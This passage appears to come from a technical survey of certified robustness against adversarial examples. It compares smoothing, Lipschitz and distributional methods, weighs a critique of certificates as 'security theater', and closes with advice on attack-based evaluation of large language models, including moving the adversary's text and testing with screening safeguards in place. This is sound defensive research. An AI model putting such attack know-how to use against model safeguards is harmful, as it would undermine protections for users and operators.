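| Randomised smoothing | No bound in training | Probabilistic, per image, usually l2 | About the same | 100 or more passes to predict, 100,000 to certify | Full-size ImageNet, with a diffusion model as denoiser | ImageNet, l2 radius 0.5: 71% certified |
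| Lipschitz networks | Above | Deterministic, per image, usually l2 | Ordinary step plus upkeep of the weights | 1 pass for both | Full-size ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet, l2 radius 1: 22.4% certified |
| Distributional robustness | Above if the penalty is large enough | On the average loss, not per image | 5 to 10 times | 1 pass to predict, one search per image for the bound | MNIST, small convolutional network | No comparable accuracy figure |

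The 71% for smoothing comes from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, the Lipschitz result from LipNeXt, and the PGD results from Bartoldson and colleagues and from AdvXL.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best PGD-trained network in the table scores twice as high as the certified ones, but much of that gap comes from its far larger size and its 10,000 times as many training images. Melis and colleagues' teacher and student make a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture. The teacher has 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the student has 36.7% under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified. Making the network certifiable therefore lowered robust accuracy by about 6 points at most, if AutoAttack's figure for the teacher is accurate. Clean accuracy fell further, from 73.6% to 53.7%.

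SortNet beats the certified ReLU networks at this radius. It builds its layers from l-infinity distances, so its Lipschitz bound applies directly to that norm. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.9%, well below AD-CERT's.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may offer "security theater" instead of security. They start from the fact that a wrong prediction can have a certificate too. Certified accuracy leaves out wrong predictions on a benchmark, where the tester knows the correct labels, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't have those labels.

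If an image lies 0.3 from the decision boundary and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across, the altered image is 0.2 beyond the boundary and can have a certificate of radius up to 0.2 for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has attacked the input. In their view, the operator can learn something reliable only from the absence of a certificate.

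Cullen and colleagues also warn that an operator who trusts the word "guarantee" may drop other protections, even though certificates for norm balls usually don't cover rotations, planted backdoors or theft of the model. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them which regions contain no adversarial examples, and therefore want only trusted users to have access to certificates.

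The argument about attacked inputs is weaker when the operator checks the size of the certified radius, as in Wong and Kolter's detection test. If an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, the operator can require a radius of 0.5, and the altered image would fail because its radius is only 0.2. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against an attacker with a known limit, but the original prediction may still be wrong, and in practice the operator has to assume what the attacker's limit is.

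With AD-CERT at 2/255, the check would also turn away up to 35% of clean CIFAR-10 images, an impractical rate for many uses.

Keeping certificates secret protects only against attackers who can see just the system's outputs, because anyone with the weights can compute the certificates themselves. A network without certificates is also no safer against rotations or backdoors. Cullen and colleagues make a good case against treating a certificate as a complete defence, but a much weaker one against computing certificates at all.

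### Three cases

When a small network must be formally verified, the number of inputs matters as much as the number of weights. A controller with five inputs may be verifiable after ordinary training, because the verifier can split the input box into smaller ones. An image classifier usually needs certified training. At small l-infinity radii, SABR and MTL-IBP give the best trade-offs among the retuned methods. At a radius of 8/255, a well-tuned IBP network does nearly as well, and SortNet is worth trying. The trainer should verify with quick linear bounds first, then use branch and bound on the images that remain unverified, and report the time limit with the result.

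The choice of method for an ImageNet classifier depends on the norm. Nobody in the work covered by the table has certified a useful share of full-size images at 4/255 in the l-infinity norm, and an l2 certificate would need a radius of about 6 to cover that threat model. PGD training is the practical option there, preferably starting from a network with large-scale adversarial pre-training. If an l2 guarantee is enough, smoothing certifies more images. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of 500 images in 2019, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network. But Lipschitz networks are far faster, and are probably the only practical option for a service that has to certify every request.

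Proving robustness is not currently realistic for a large language or multimodal model, so the evaluation has to rely on attacks. The tester should include attacks that were not used in training and report the compute spent on each. Changing where the adversary's text appears is an easy test to run, but none of Howe and colleagues' models reliably passed it. The final test should use real tokens, even if training used attacks on embeddings. Developers should also keep separate safeguards, such as models that screen inputs and outputs, and attack the whole system with those safeguards on.
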